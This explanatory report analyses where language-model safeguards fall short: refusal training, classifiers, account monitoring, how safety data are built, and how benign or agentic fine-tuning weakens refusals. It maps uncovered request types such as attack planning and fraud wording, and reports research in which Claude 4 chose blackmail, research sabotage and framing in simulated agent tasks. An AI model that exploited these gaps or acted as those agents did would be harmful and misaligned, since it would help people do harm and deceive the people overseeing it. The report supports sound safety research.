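# Coverage gaps in language-model safeguards: planning, operations and autonomous action

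## What safeguards are meant to cover

A safeguard on a language model is any measure meant to stop the model from helping someone do harm. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them train them to decline harmful requests, run separate software that checks their inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. These measures work better for some requests than for others. A model may decline a direct question about a weapon and yet help the same person draw up a schedule, a supply list and a route for using it, even when the purpose is plain from the conversation. This can happen without any attempt to trick the model, because the person is asking for a kind of help the designers did not have in mind.

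### The layers

Developers combine several safeguards because each one misses things. A 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large AI developers, describes this practice. It lists the user's message, the model's reply, the rest of the conversation and the user's past dealings with the service as material that automated checks can examine. Most checks examine only some of these.

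The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it declines similar requests without further prompting. Without a feature that carries over information from the user's other conversations, the model has only the text of the current one to go on when a new request arrives. That text can be enough to show what the user intends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that came out that September, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the conversation as a whole reveals the user's intent, though usually no single message does. OpenAI also ran those tests with a feature it calls safety context, which gathers warning signs from separate conversations.

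A classifier is a separate model that runs alongside the main model, reads its inputs, outputs or internal activity, and flags or blocks prohibited content. In the main system that OpenAI describes for Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model matches the reply to a category in a catalogue of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, the system also checks the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system withholds the text until a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

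Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has a similar arrangement with a longer list of topics. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), the model's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The system then refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model. Fraud and violent attack are on neither company's list, so these classifiers will not catch such requests if refusal training misses them.

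Developers monitor accounts to catch misuse that only shows over time. OpenAI points out that in cybersecurity, a user can assemble something harmful from steps that are each permissible. An account that crosses a set risk threshold goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, which can lead to anything from closer monitoring to a ban. As a middle course, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

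Account monitoring can't always distinguish individual users, because a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models may serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, but if they don't, the account history covers only the business as a whole. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that some forms of misuse are hard to detect by monitoring users, and that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research.

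None of these layers can determine a purpose that the user has not stated. This is a problem for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and someone who hopes to release a virus may use the same words to ask how it spreads. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges requests by content alone will therefore turn away some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through.

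Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Developers can usually reduce harmful answers by accepting more over-refusal. In Anthropic's tests of cyber requests made to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also over-refused more. OpenAI set its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. Because some of the people affected would be doing legitimate work, it gave them a button to retry the request on a less capable model.

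The other option is to limit access according to who the user is. Wybitul proposes matching verified credentials, such as an institutional affiliation, to categories of output. OpenAI already uses a similar approach for cybersecurity, called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that require a working demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable, OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which level of access it describes.

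All the layers except refusal training depend on the developer or another host controlling the user's access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without going through a host. Bengio and colleagues note that the use of open-weight models is harder to monitor, and that their refusal training is much easier to remove than a closed model's.

### Category, request type and setting

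The misuse category is the kind of harm someone seeks, such as biological weapons, fraud or a violent attack. The request type is the kind of help they want, which may be information, planning, operational support while an activity is under way, or autonomous action, where the model does the work itself. Someone planning a fraud or an attack can want any of these four kinds of help. The misuse category and request type are easy to confuse because people tend to picture each harm with one typical request, such as how to make a weapon.

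The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found that protection is uneven across categories. Developers also set different limits within a category. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps defenders, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers. In biology, OpenAI worries less about any single answer than about repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, because it expects that a would-be attacker would need it. This report calls such help operational support, and a test made up of factual questions would largely miss it.

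Autonomous action requires an agent, a language model that acts through tools, often over many steps. Its tool calls are structured commands that make software do things such as run a search, send an email or place an order. When an agent takes harmful actions that no user asked for, the problem is different from misuse, and OpenAI treats it as a separate route to harm with its own monitoring.

The third axis is the setting of the request, which includes whether the model is acting as a chatbot or an agent, the language used, and the length of the conversation. For agents, OpenAI scores the actions taken as well as the final reply, which is sensible because an agent could send a harmful message and then say in its reply that it should not have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists help with planning a violent attack and committing fraud among the harmful requests it considers in agentic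 settings. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, which include many languages of the Global South. Anthropic reports separately on single requests and on conversations of several turns. It found that Opus 5 had high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests, but over several turns its replies tended to be longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted.

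Put together, the axes make a grid. The table fills in a corner of it with invented requests, for three categories.

| Misuse category | Information | Planning | Operational support | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | What makes a pathogen dangerous | A work plan for a laboratory | Advice when an experiment fails | An agent orders the equipment |
| Fraud | How a type of scam works | Whom to approach, and in what order | Wording for the next reply to a victim | An agent writes to the victims itself |
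| Violent attack | How a weapon works | A schedule, a supply list and a route | Advice on the day, when something changes | An agent books the travel |

The columns overlap (a supply list is information as well as part of a plan), and some cells are more dangerous than others, but the grid shows roughly how much safeguards have to cover. Suppose the setting can vary in just three ways: chat or agent, English or one other language, and short or long conversation. That makes eight settings. The nine cells in the first three columns can occur in all eight, and the three cells for autonomous action can occur only in the four that involve an agent, for a total of 84 combinations. Adding a few more categories and languages brings the total into the hundreds, so testers have to choose which combinations to test.

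### Coverage and robustness

Coverage is the share of relevant combinations in which a safeguard works, or in which a test checks it. Deciding which combinations are relevant, and how much weight to give each, takes judgement. A coverage gap is a combination in which the model answers or carries out a plain harmful request, or one that no test examines. Robustness is how well a safeguard that works on plain requests holds up against deliberate attempts to defeat it. The best-known kind of attempt is the jailbreak, an input designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse.

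A model has a coverage gap if it answers a plain request for an attack schedule, whereas its robustness is weak if it refuses the request but answers after a jailbreak. Answering a plain request in a language the developer neglected is also a coverage gap, because the person asking has not attacked the safeguards.

A model's score on refusal tests can differ greatly from its score against jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the prompts in the most severe class of OpenAI's biology refusal tests, but it resisted a fixed set of severe biology jailbreaks only 10.3% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the test's design, since OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, and it warns that the result does not represent ordinary traffic. Both figures also measure the model without the classifiers that surround it in use. Even so, anyone who saw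 only the first figure would have badly misjudged the model's resistance to attack. For Astra, which had new robustness training, the corresponding figures are 99.8% and 98.2%.

A model can also be robust but have poor coverage, and jailbreak tests are poorly suited to revealing this because they cover only the categories and requests that the testers thought to include. The fixed set that OpenAI used spans biology, violence and cybersecurity, so a high score on it is no evidence about how a model handles fraud. Success against disguised questions is also little evidence about how a model handles undisguised requests for planning.

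Many published failure rates mix the two problems. The 94.3% above is an example, because OpenAI drew the prompts for its biology refusal tests from synthetic data, real use and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The 5.7% that failed could be plain requests, attacks or some of each. OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to a pool of difficult requests from real use and adversarial testers, but this result does not show which weakness was reduced. The difference matters for fixing the remaining failures, because training on more jailbreaks helps a model maintain refusals it already makes but may do little for a kind of request it does not recognise as harmful.

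Failure rates also depend on who decides what a model should refuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with its own set of biological requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and Astra refused 82.9%, while the share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. Some of the 17.1% that Astra did not refuse are probably gaps. Others may be requests that OpenAI never meant to block, and SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied considerably in risk.

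## How safety training data are made and what they leave out

Models learn to refuse from examples, so a gap in what a model refuses often starts as a gap in the examples. Leading laboratories describe their methods, sometimes in detail, but do not publish how many prompts in their refusal data cover each kind of harm or each kind of help. *STAR-1* (2025), a small open safety dataset, set out to follow OpenAI's published method but had to write its own policies, because earlier work had supplied neither concrete policies nor data. Claims about what the data leave out therefore rest on open datasets, published methods and the behaviour of finished models.

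### From a policy to a trained model

A typical developer writes a policy, divides it into categories, collects seed prompts for each category, uses a model to generate more prompts from them, labels the results, and trains on them. Some developers merge or reorder these steps, but any step can leave out some kinds of request.

The developer's policy limits what safety training data cover. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, is fairly broad. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) counts advice that helps a user carry out a violent act as a harmful instruction, which includes planning advice. The detailed policies used in training can be narrower. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, the test was whether a prompt sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah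 and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, which is based on whether the model's answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The new policy lists procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and ideation. Troubleshooting is a form of operational support, so the new policy explicitly covers a kind of help that the old wording could miss. Logistics is not on the list, so whoever applies the policy has to decide whether a timetable counts as procedural guidance.

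OpenAI's method assumes that every safety prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and that each category has its own written rules. Because these categories are topics of harm, a team can write prompts for every category without including any planning requests or agent tasks. Some requests also fit two topics. *STAR-1*, for example, classifies a question about writing a deceptive email to steal banking details under privacy and personal data. That is reasonable, but the request is also a fraud, and rules about personal data may barely cover manipulating a victim.

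Seed prompts tend to reflect harms that their writers already know about. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations testing chatbots to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms and to write precise prompts that each target a single risk. This makes sense for testing, since a tester wants to know which risk a failure belongs to. The same approach to training data would favour a direct question about a weapon over a long conversation about dates, travel and equipment.

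Dataset builders have another reason to favor short questions, which take less work to produce than planning requests. A person can write a one-line question in seconds, and a reviewer can label it almost as fast. A realistic planning request needs a goal, a setting and enough detail to make the plan worth asking for, and it may need several turns.

Reusing old prompts saves even more work. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier safety test sets, and at least six of those it lists took some of their prompts from existing datasets. Training sets also reuse prompts. For *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took requests from an open dataset called BeaverTails, sorted them into twelve categories with GPT-4o, and filtered them down to 500 examples. If the original writers rarely thought to include planning, a dataset built this way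 will rarely cover it either, however carefully the later team checks each example.

A dataset expanded by a model can look more varied than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier, documents its training data unusually fully. Its developers warn that a generator given only a coarse instruction falls back on a few typical cases. To prevent this, they vary each narrow subcategory of harm by framing (a direct request, role play or a hypothetical), level of detail, and format (prose, a list, or question and answer). All three concern the form of a request, so a request for a plan, or for an agent to do the work, appears only if a subcategory or seed prompt already calls for it. Agent tasks are also harder to generate, since they need simulated tools, and writing them by hand costs too much at training scale, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues point out in *AgentAlign* (2025).

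Planning requests are probably hardest to cover at the labelling stage. A labeller can judge a request for instructions to make a nerve agent from the request alone, but can judge a request for a timetable, a packing list and a route only if the conversation reveals its purpose. If the labeller marks such a request harmless, the model learns to help with it, and if the labeller discards it as unclear, the model learns nothing about it. Adding a sentence that states the harmful purpose solves the labelling problem but makes the example easier to judge than many of the requests the finished model will receive.

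Yuan and colleagues show how much refusal training can depend on apparent intent. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one.

OpenAI's response was to grade the answer instead of the request, an approach it calls safe-completion training. During reinforcement learning, one reward model gives each answer a safety score *s* and another gives it a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

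*r* = *h* × *s*

A plainly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can receive a good reward. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this approach improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones.

Safe-completion training reduces the need to guess the user's intent, but it still depends on written rules. The safety score measures an answer against the rules for the prompt's category, so a harmful answer that those rules don't cover could get the top score. Logistics requests are also difficult for this method, because someone planning to attack a concert may ask for the same route as someone attending it. OpenAI's policy does address clearly expressed intent to harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even high-level information that it could otherwise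 provide.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labelled examples, often followed by reinforcement learning. Adding more refusal data can backfire. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three open models on mathematics problems mixed with safety examples, and found that better safety generally came with more over-refusal. A small number of examples from one safety dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced the success rate of harmful prompts, but adding more sometimes raised it again. *DataRx* suggests that the examples covered too narrow a range of risks, so the model overfitted to them. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, adding examples to a narrow dataset can make a model less safe.

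The refusals in open data are also very similar to one another. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) examines four sets of safety data, including more than 100,000 examples from the open Tulu 3 training mixture. The prompts vary, but many of the replies follow the same apologetic template. Such replies show the model that it should refuse, but they include no reason that it could apply to a different sort of request.

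### Counting what is in the data

The best-known count of refusal prompts is more than two years old and covers test sets. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie and colleagues took ten earlier datasets, broke up their vague categories (such as "illegal activities") and built a common list of 44 topics. They used GPT-4 to sort the old prompts into this list, and four of the researchers reviewed the prompts that did not fit and revised the list until they agreed it needed no more changes.

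System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented in the old prompts, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy were heavily underrepresented. Fraud had more than three times as many prompts as self-harm. This imbalance looks like the result of many small teams each choosing the examples that came to mind, rather than a judgement about which harms matter more.

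Xie and colleagues corrected the imbalance by writing new prompts until every topic had ten, for a total of 440. They also reworded each prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, appeals to authority, ciphers and other languages. This balances the topics and the wording, but not the kind of help requested. One of the terrorism prompts asks the model to pick out targets, which is a planning request, but nothing in the design ensures that the other topics have one. Another test set in their review, ALERT, has a separate category called "criminal planning", which is a different approach from testing, for each kind of harm, whether the model refuses to help plan it.

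These counts show what researchers thought of when they tried to list harmful requests, and the people who write training prompts probably think of similar things. But the counts aren't direct evidence of what the models of the time learned, since developers may have trained on quite different material.

More recent work on open safety data has paid much attention to dataset size. According to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), safety datasets are generally large, and the training costs of a comprehensive one that includes over-refusal examples are high. That gives researchers a reason to look for small, carefully chosen sets. *STAR-1* has about 1,000 examples. Dividing them evenly among eight categories and four request types would leave about 31 for each combination. Small sets can work well on standard tests, but they leave little room for unusual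 requests unless someone deliberately includes them.

The laboratories have released only partial information about their safety training data. Yuan and colleagues evaluated their models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of which concerned illicit wrongdoing, a category that includes biology and cybersecurity. These figures describe the evaluation set, not the training data, and the breakdown by topic doesn't show how many users wanted a plan.

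When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat in which the model did not act as an agent using tools. Anthropic reported this after investigating why its models had behaved badly of their own accord in simulated agent tasks, which is a separate problem from misuse. It concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, and that in those situations the model had fallen back on tendencies from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from a large body of text. This evidence covers one company and one generation of models, but it directly shows that a leading developer's safety data once included very little on autonomous action, and that the developer found out afterwards from the model's behaviour.

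### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly examples of the less common combinations become scarce. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training prompts spread evenly over ten misuse categories, each with the four request types, for a total of 40 cells. The real proportions of request types are not public, so the table shows several possible shares for information requests, with the remaining prompts divided evenly among the other 30 cells.

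| Share of prompts that ask for information | Prompts in each information cell | Prompts in each other cell |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (an even split) | 250 | 250 |
| 70% | 700 | 100 |
| 85% | 850 | 50 |
| 95% | 950 | about 17 |

At 85%, the training data contain 17 times as many questions about how a fraud works as requests to plan one. Assuming that categories are equal in size is generous, given what Xie and colleagues found. A category with a third of the average share would have about 333 prompts. At the same 85%, about 17 of those would be for planning, or three or four in each of five languages.

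Fifty examples may be enough for a cell if what the model learns from other cells carries over to it. Jin and colleagues noticeably changed the behaviour of small models with 500 examples in total. The less the learning carries over, the more of a problem the small cells are. A developer could also miss this weakness in the overall test score, because planning would make up about 5% of a test set with the same proportions as the 85% row. A model that failed every planning request and passed everything else would still score about 95%.

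### Generating data from written rules

Developers can avoid some of these shortages by having a model generate the data from written rules. OpenAI's published method uses the rules to train the main model, while Anthropic's uses them to train separate classifiers.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in text (a chain of thought) before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then takes prompts already sorted by safety category, adds the rules for that category to the start of each prompt, and has a model reason about the rules and answer. A separate reward model, which is also given the rules, filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it has to learn the rules and recall them without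 having them in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

In principle, a model trained this way can handle requests not named in the rules, because it has learned to reason about a policy instead of matching requests to past examples. OpenAI reports that the method generalises strongly to safety situations outside the training data. The categories still determine which prompts enter the process, which rules accompany each prompt, and what the reward model checks.

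Jin and colleagues tested a version of the idea on open models, with mixed results. They compared long, detailed rules with a short general instruction plus worked cases showing how to judge particular requests. Higher scores meant greater harmfulness. On undisguised requests, Llama 3 8B scored 0.64 with no added instructions, 2.28 with the long rules and 0.00 with the cases. Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model and so more like OpenAI's, scored 7.02 with no added instructions, 1.20 with the rules and 0.24 with the cases. Fine-tuning the two models on reasoning from cases also gave lower scores than fine-tuning them on reasoning from rules.

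Jin and colleagues believe that long lists of rules draw a model's attention to the hazards they name and away from those they leave out. If so, a more thorough policy could make an unlisted kind of request slightly more likely to get through. This explanation is less well supported than the scores, because it relies on examples of the models' reasoning and the scores do not separate named hazards from unnamed ones. The models they tested were also much weaker than OpenAI's. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), another study with open models, traces unsafe behaviour after this kind of training to the base model. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude 4, saying that it fell back on older tendencies in situations its safety training had not covered.

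*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates training data from a "constitution", a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The example for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production, and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes queries across all these categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples, applies known jailbreak techniques to them, and uses a model to generate further attacks. It also adds ordinary harmless material to limit over-refusal.

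Two classifiers learn from the results. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the main model produces it, estimating at each step whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway through.

In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model with classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them. However, the extra variety in the training data comes from changes that preserve the meaning of a request, so it makes the classifiers more robust on the topics in the constitution but adds no new topics or kinds of help. Sharma and colleagues designed the system to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested it in a chatbot with preset questions, so their results don't show how well it would work in other settings.

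Of the two methods, only deliberative alignment offers much hope of covering cases its rules do not name. Constitutional classifiers are practical to update, because a developer can add a line to the constitution and generate new data, but someone must first notice the omission. The chemical-weapons rules also show that a constitution can cover more than factual questions, since they include acquiring materials, which is a matter of logistics.

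*HaloGuard 1.0* tried to reduce omissions by using a far longer list of categories. It adapted Anthropic's method to 29 areas of harm, from biological weapons to fraud and violence, and 17 areas of harmless content, with 2,940 subcategories in all. The developers generated about 1.26 million records, nearly half of which are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. This averages about 430 records per subcategory, spread across 46 languages. Even at this scale, the developers acknowledge that the data can only be as complete as the list is detailed. They include a catch-all category for general harms, but someone still has to decide which examples belong in it.

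## Why learned refusals do not always carry over to new kinds of request

Developers cannot write a refusal for every harmful question, but models routinely decline questions that their training examples don't cover. They can do this because of generalisation, which means that what a model learns from some examples affects how it responds to others. If refusals learned from questions about fraud carried over fully to requests for help planning a fraud, three or four planning examples would be enough. However, the evidence suggests that carry-over depends heavily on what the examples contain, and that later training can undo it.

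### Mismatched generalisation

The best-known explanation for why refusals fail to carry over is what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model learns many abilities that its safety training never covers. When a request draws on one of those abilities, the model can follow the instruction, but what it learned about refusing may not apply.

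Wei and colleagues sought to explain jailbreaks using evidence from attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time. The mismatch they describe, between what a model can do and what its safety training covers, could also leave a coverage gap without any attack if a plain request fell outside the safety data. For example, models learn to draw up schedules and operate software from training other than safety training.

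The evidence for the idea was indirect, because Wei and colleagues inferred what the safety data lacked from how the models behaved. They also described a second kind of failure, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse, and a single bad answer can involve both kinds. They predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, and might make it worse, unless developers extended safety training to match. This prediction has held up fairly well, and it fits Anthropic's experience with Claude 4, where safety data made up mostly of chat stopped being enough once the models worked as agents.

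Learned refusals often carry over only partly to new kinds of request. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that training open models to refuse in plain text also made some of them less likely to call a tool for a harmful request, although some harmful calls remained.

### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, investigated why Claude 4 had behaved badly in simulated agent tasks and compared several ways of correcting it. The main test put the model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. No user asked for any of this, so the results are only indirect evidence about misuse, but they show which kinds of training data affect behaviour in situations the data don't contain.

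To reduce this misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated training situations structured like those in the test. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words), in which the model did not take the unethical option. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test runs before training on these transcripts and still did in 15% afterwards.

They then had the model generate new answers to similar situations, with extra instructions such as to be open about its reasoning and to respect established rules. They removed those instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the choice more often, whereas the earlier ones had tended to simply pass over the unethical option. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of data, to 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%.

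In another dataset, called "difficult advice", a user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model for advice. The model gives a considered answer based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave and why. None of these chats resemble the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no actions. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced test results as good as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases.

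The unfamiliar setting can't explain this result by itself. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. This is reasonable, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, and they say they can't fully explain several of their findings. If their conclusion also applies to misuse, the brief apologetic refusals common in open safety datasets are a poor choice of training material.

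Separate audits gave a clearer reason to distrust training on test-like cases. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated assessment that covers a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in it, while the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score of those compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A developer that tried to fix a planning gap with prompts modelled on a planning test could be misled in the same way, because the score would improve whether or not the gap had closed.

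Training material can be even further removed from the test and still help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering them, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the agent test. Because the tool descriptions and instructions changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

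These results are encouraging for developers who can't write examples for every combination of misuse category, request type and setting. But they may not transfer fully to requests for planning or operational support. In Anthropic's test, the model itself would commit the blackmail, so the wrongdoing is easy to see. When someone asks for a timetable, the harm comes from what that person will do with it, and a model with good principles could still miss it. The experiments also come from one company, which ran them mainly on its small and mid-sized models.

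Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement from people who study the models' internal workings, and it concerns character more than refusals. It is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempt also generalised poorly. They found methods that did better on their tests, but this doesn't make good generalisation the normal result.

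What a model learns from a set of examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if those documents differed. So even a complete count of a developer's refusal examples would not be enough to determine what the finished model refuses.

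### How later training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also shrink coverage that a developer has already achieved. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, which changes the same network that produces the refusals. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, nothing in them trains the model to keep refusing.

Very little training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. It complied after fine-tuning on 1,600 general instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, but still refused when it was instead given the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

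Cao and colleagues repeated this with seven open models, training each one three times on each dataset. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, another general instruction set did so in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Mathematics problems weakened it in one of the seven models, and medical exam questions in none. General instruction data may weaken refusal more because they train the model to answer whatever it receives, while training on a narrow exercise mostly doesn't change how it handles other requests.

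Fine-tuning a model to act as an agent is also narrow in some ways, but it teaches the model to carry out instructions. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on harmless web-browsing tasks, and the same three plus two closed models on harmless coding tasks. They then tested each model on harmless and harmful tasks of the kind it had been trained on. The table gives the results before and after fine-tuning, rounded to whole percentages.

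| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, coding | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
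| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All the models completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but probably for different reasons. An agent that gets better at using websites will also get better at misusing them, even if it is no more willing to do so. Qwen completed four times as many harmful web tasks as before, although it refused more of them. GLM also refused slightly more. Llama's coding results are better evidence of a loss of refusals, because it refused fewer harmful tasks and completed more of them, while its success on harmless tasks did not change. The harmful and harmless coding tasks come from different tests, so even this comparison is approximate.

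Before any fine-tuning, the three open models refused between 3% and 32% of harmful web tasks. Agentic fine-tuning made them refuse fewer in several cases, but their refusal rates were already low.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect that ordinary refusal tests don't detect. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model to answer harmless factual questions by searching, and rewarded correct answers in the right format (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*). They then gave the models harmful instructions from four standard test sets, covering subjects such as cybercrime and fake news.

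Search training seemed to leave Qwen's and Llama's refusals of plain requests intact. Average refusal scores before and after training differed by less than a point for both models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The search-trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences of money laundering. But when a search came before the model had a chance to refuse, the search-trained models tended to send a series of harmful queries, and the safety score for their queries was up to about 69% lower than that of the original models.

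Yang and colleagues attribute the models' harmful search queries to the reward used in training. A query that closely matches the question is more likely to find the answer, so training favours close matches, which are themselves harmful when the request is harmful. Over 200 training steps, they found that queries became less safe as the models answered ordinary questions more accurately.

The experiment used a deliberate trigger to make the model search earlier, so this is mainly a finding about robustness. It could become a coverage gap in a product that always searches before it answers. Even on plain requests, the search-trained Llama model with web access sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases, despite a refusal score above 96. Search training may not be the cause, since the original model's scores on plain requests were similar. A test of only the written replies would have missed the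 harmful queries.

Both studies used fairly small or older models and added no safety examples to the new training, though leading developers can mix such examples in. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage were themselves meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show that refusals survive long training on search, coding or other agent work.

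### Unrecognised harm and unrefused harm

When a model helps with a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and not refused. These failures need different remedies, but a refusal rate doesn't show which one occurred. "Recognise" here means only that something in the model's internal activity, or in its answer to a direct question, distinguishes the request from a harmless one.

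For refusals lost through fine-tuning, the second explanation has strong support. Cao and colleagues examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, 84 of which had weakened refusals. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

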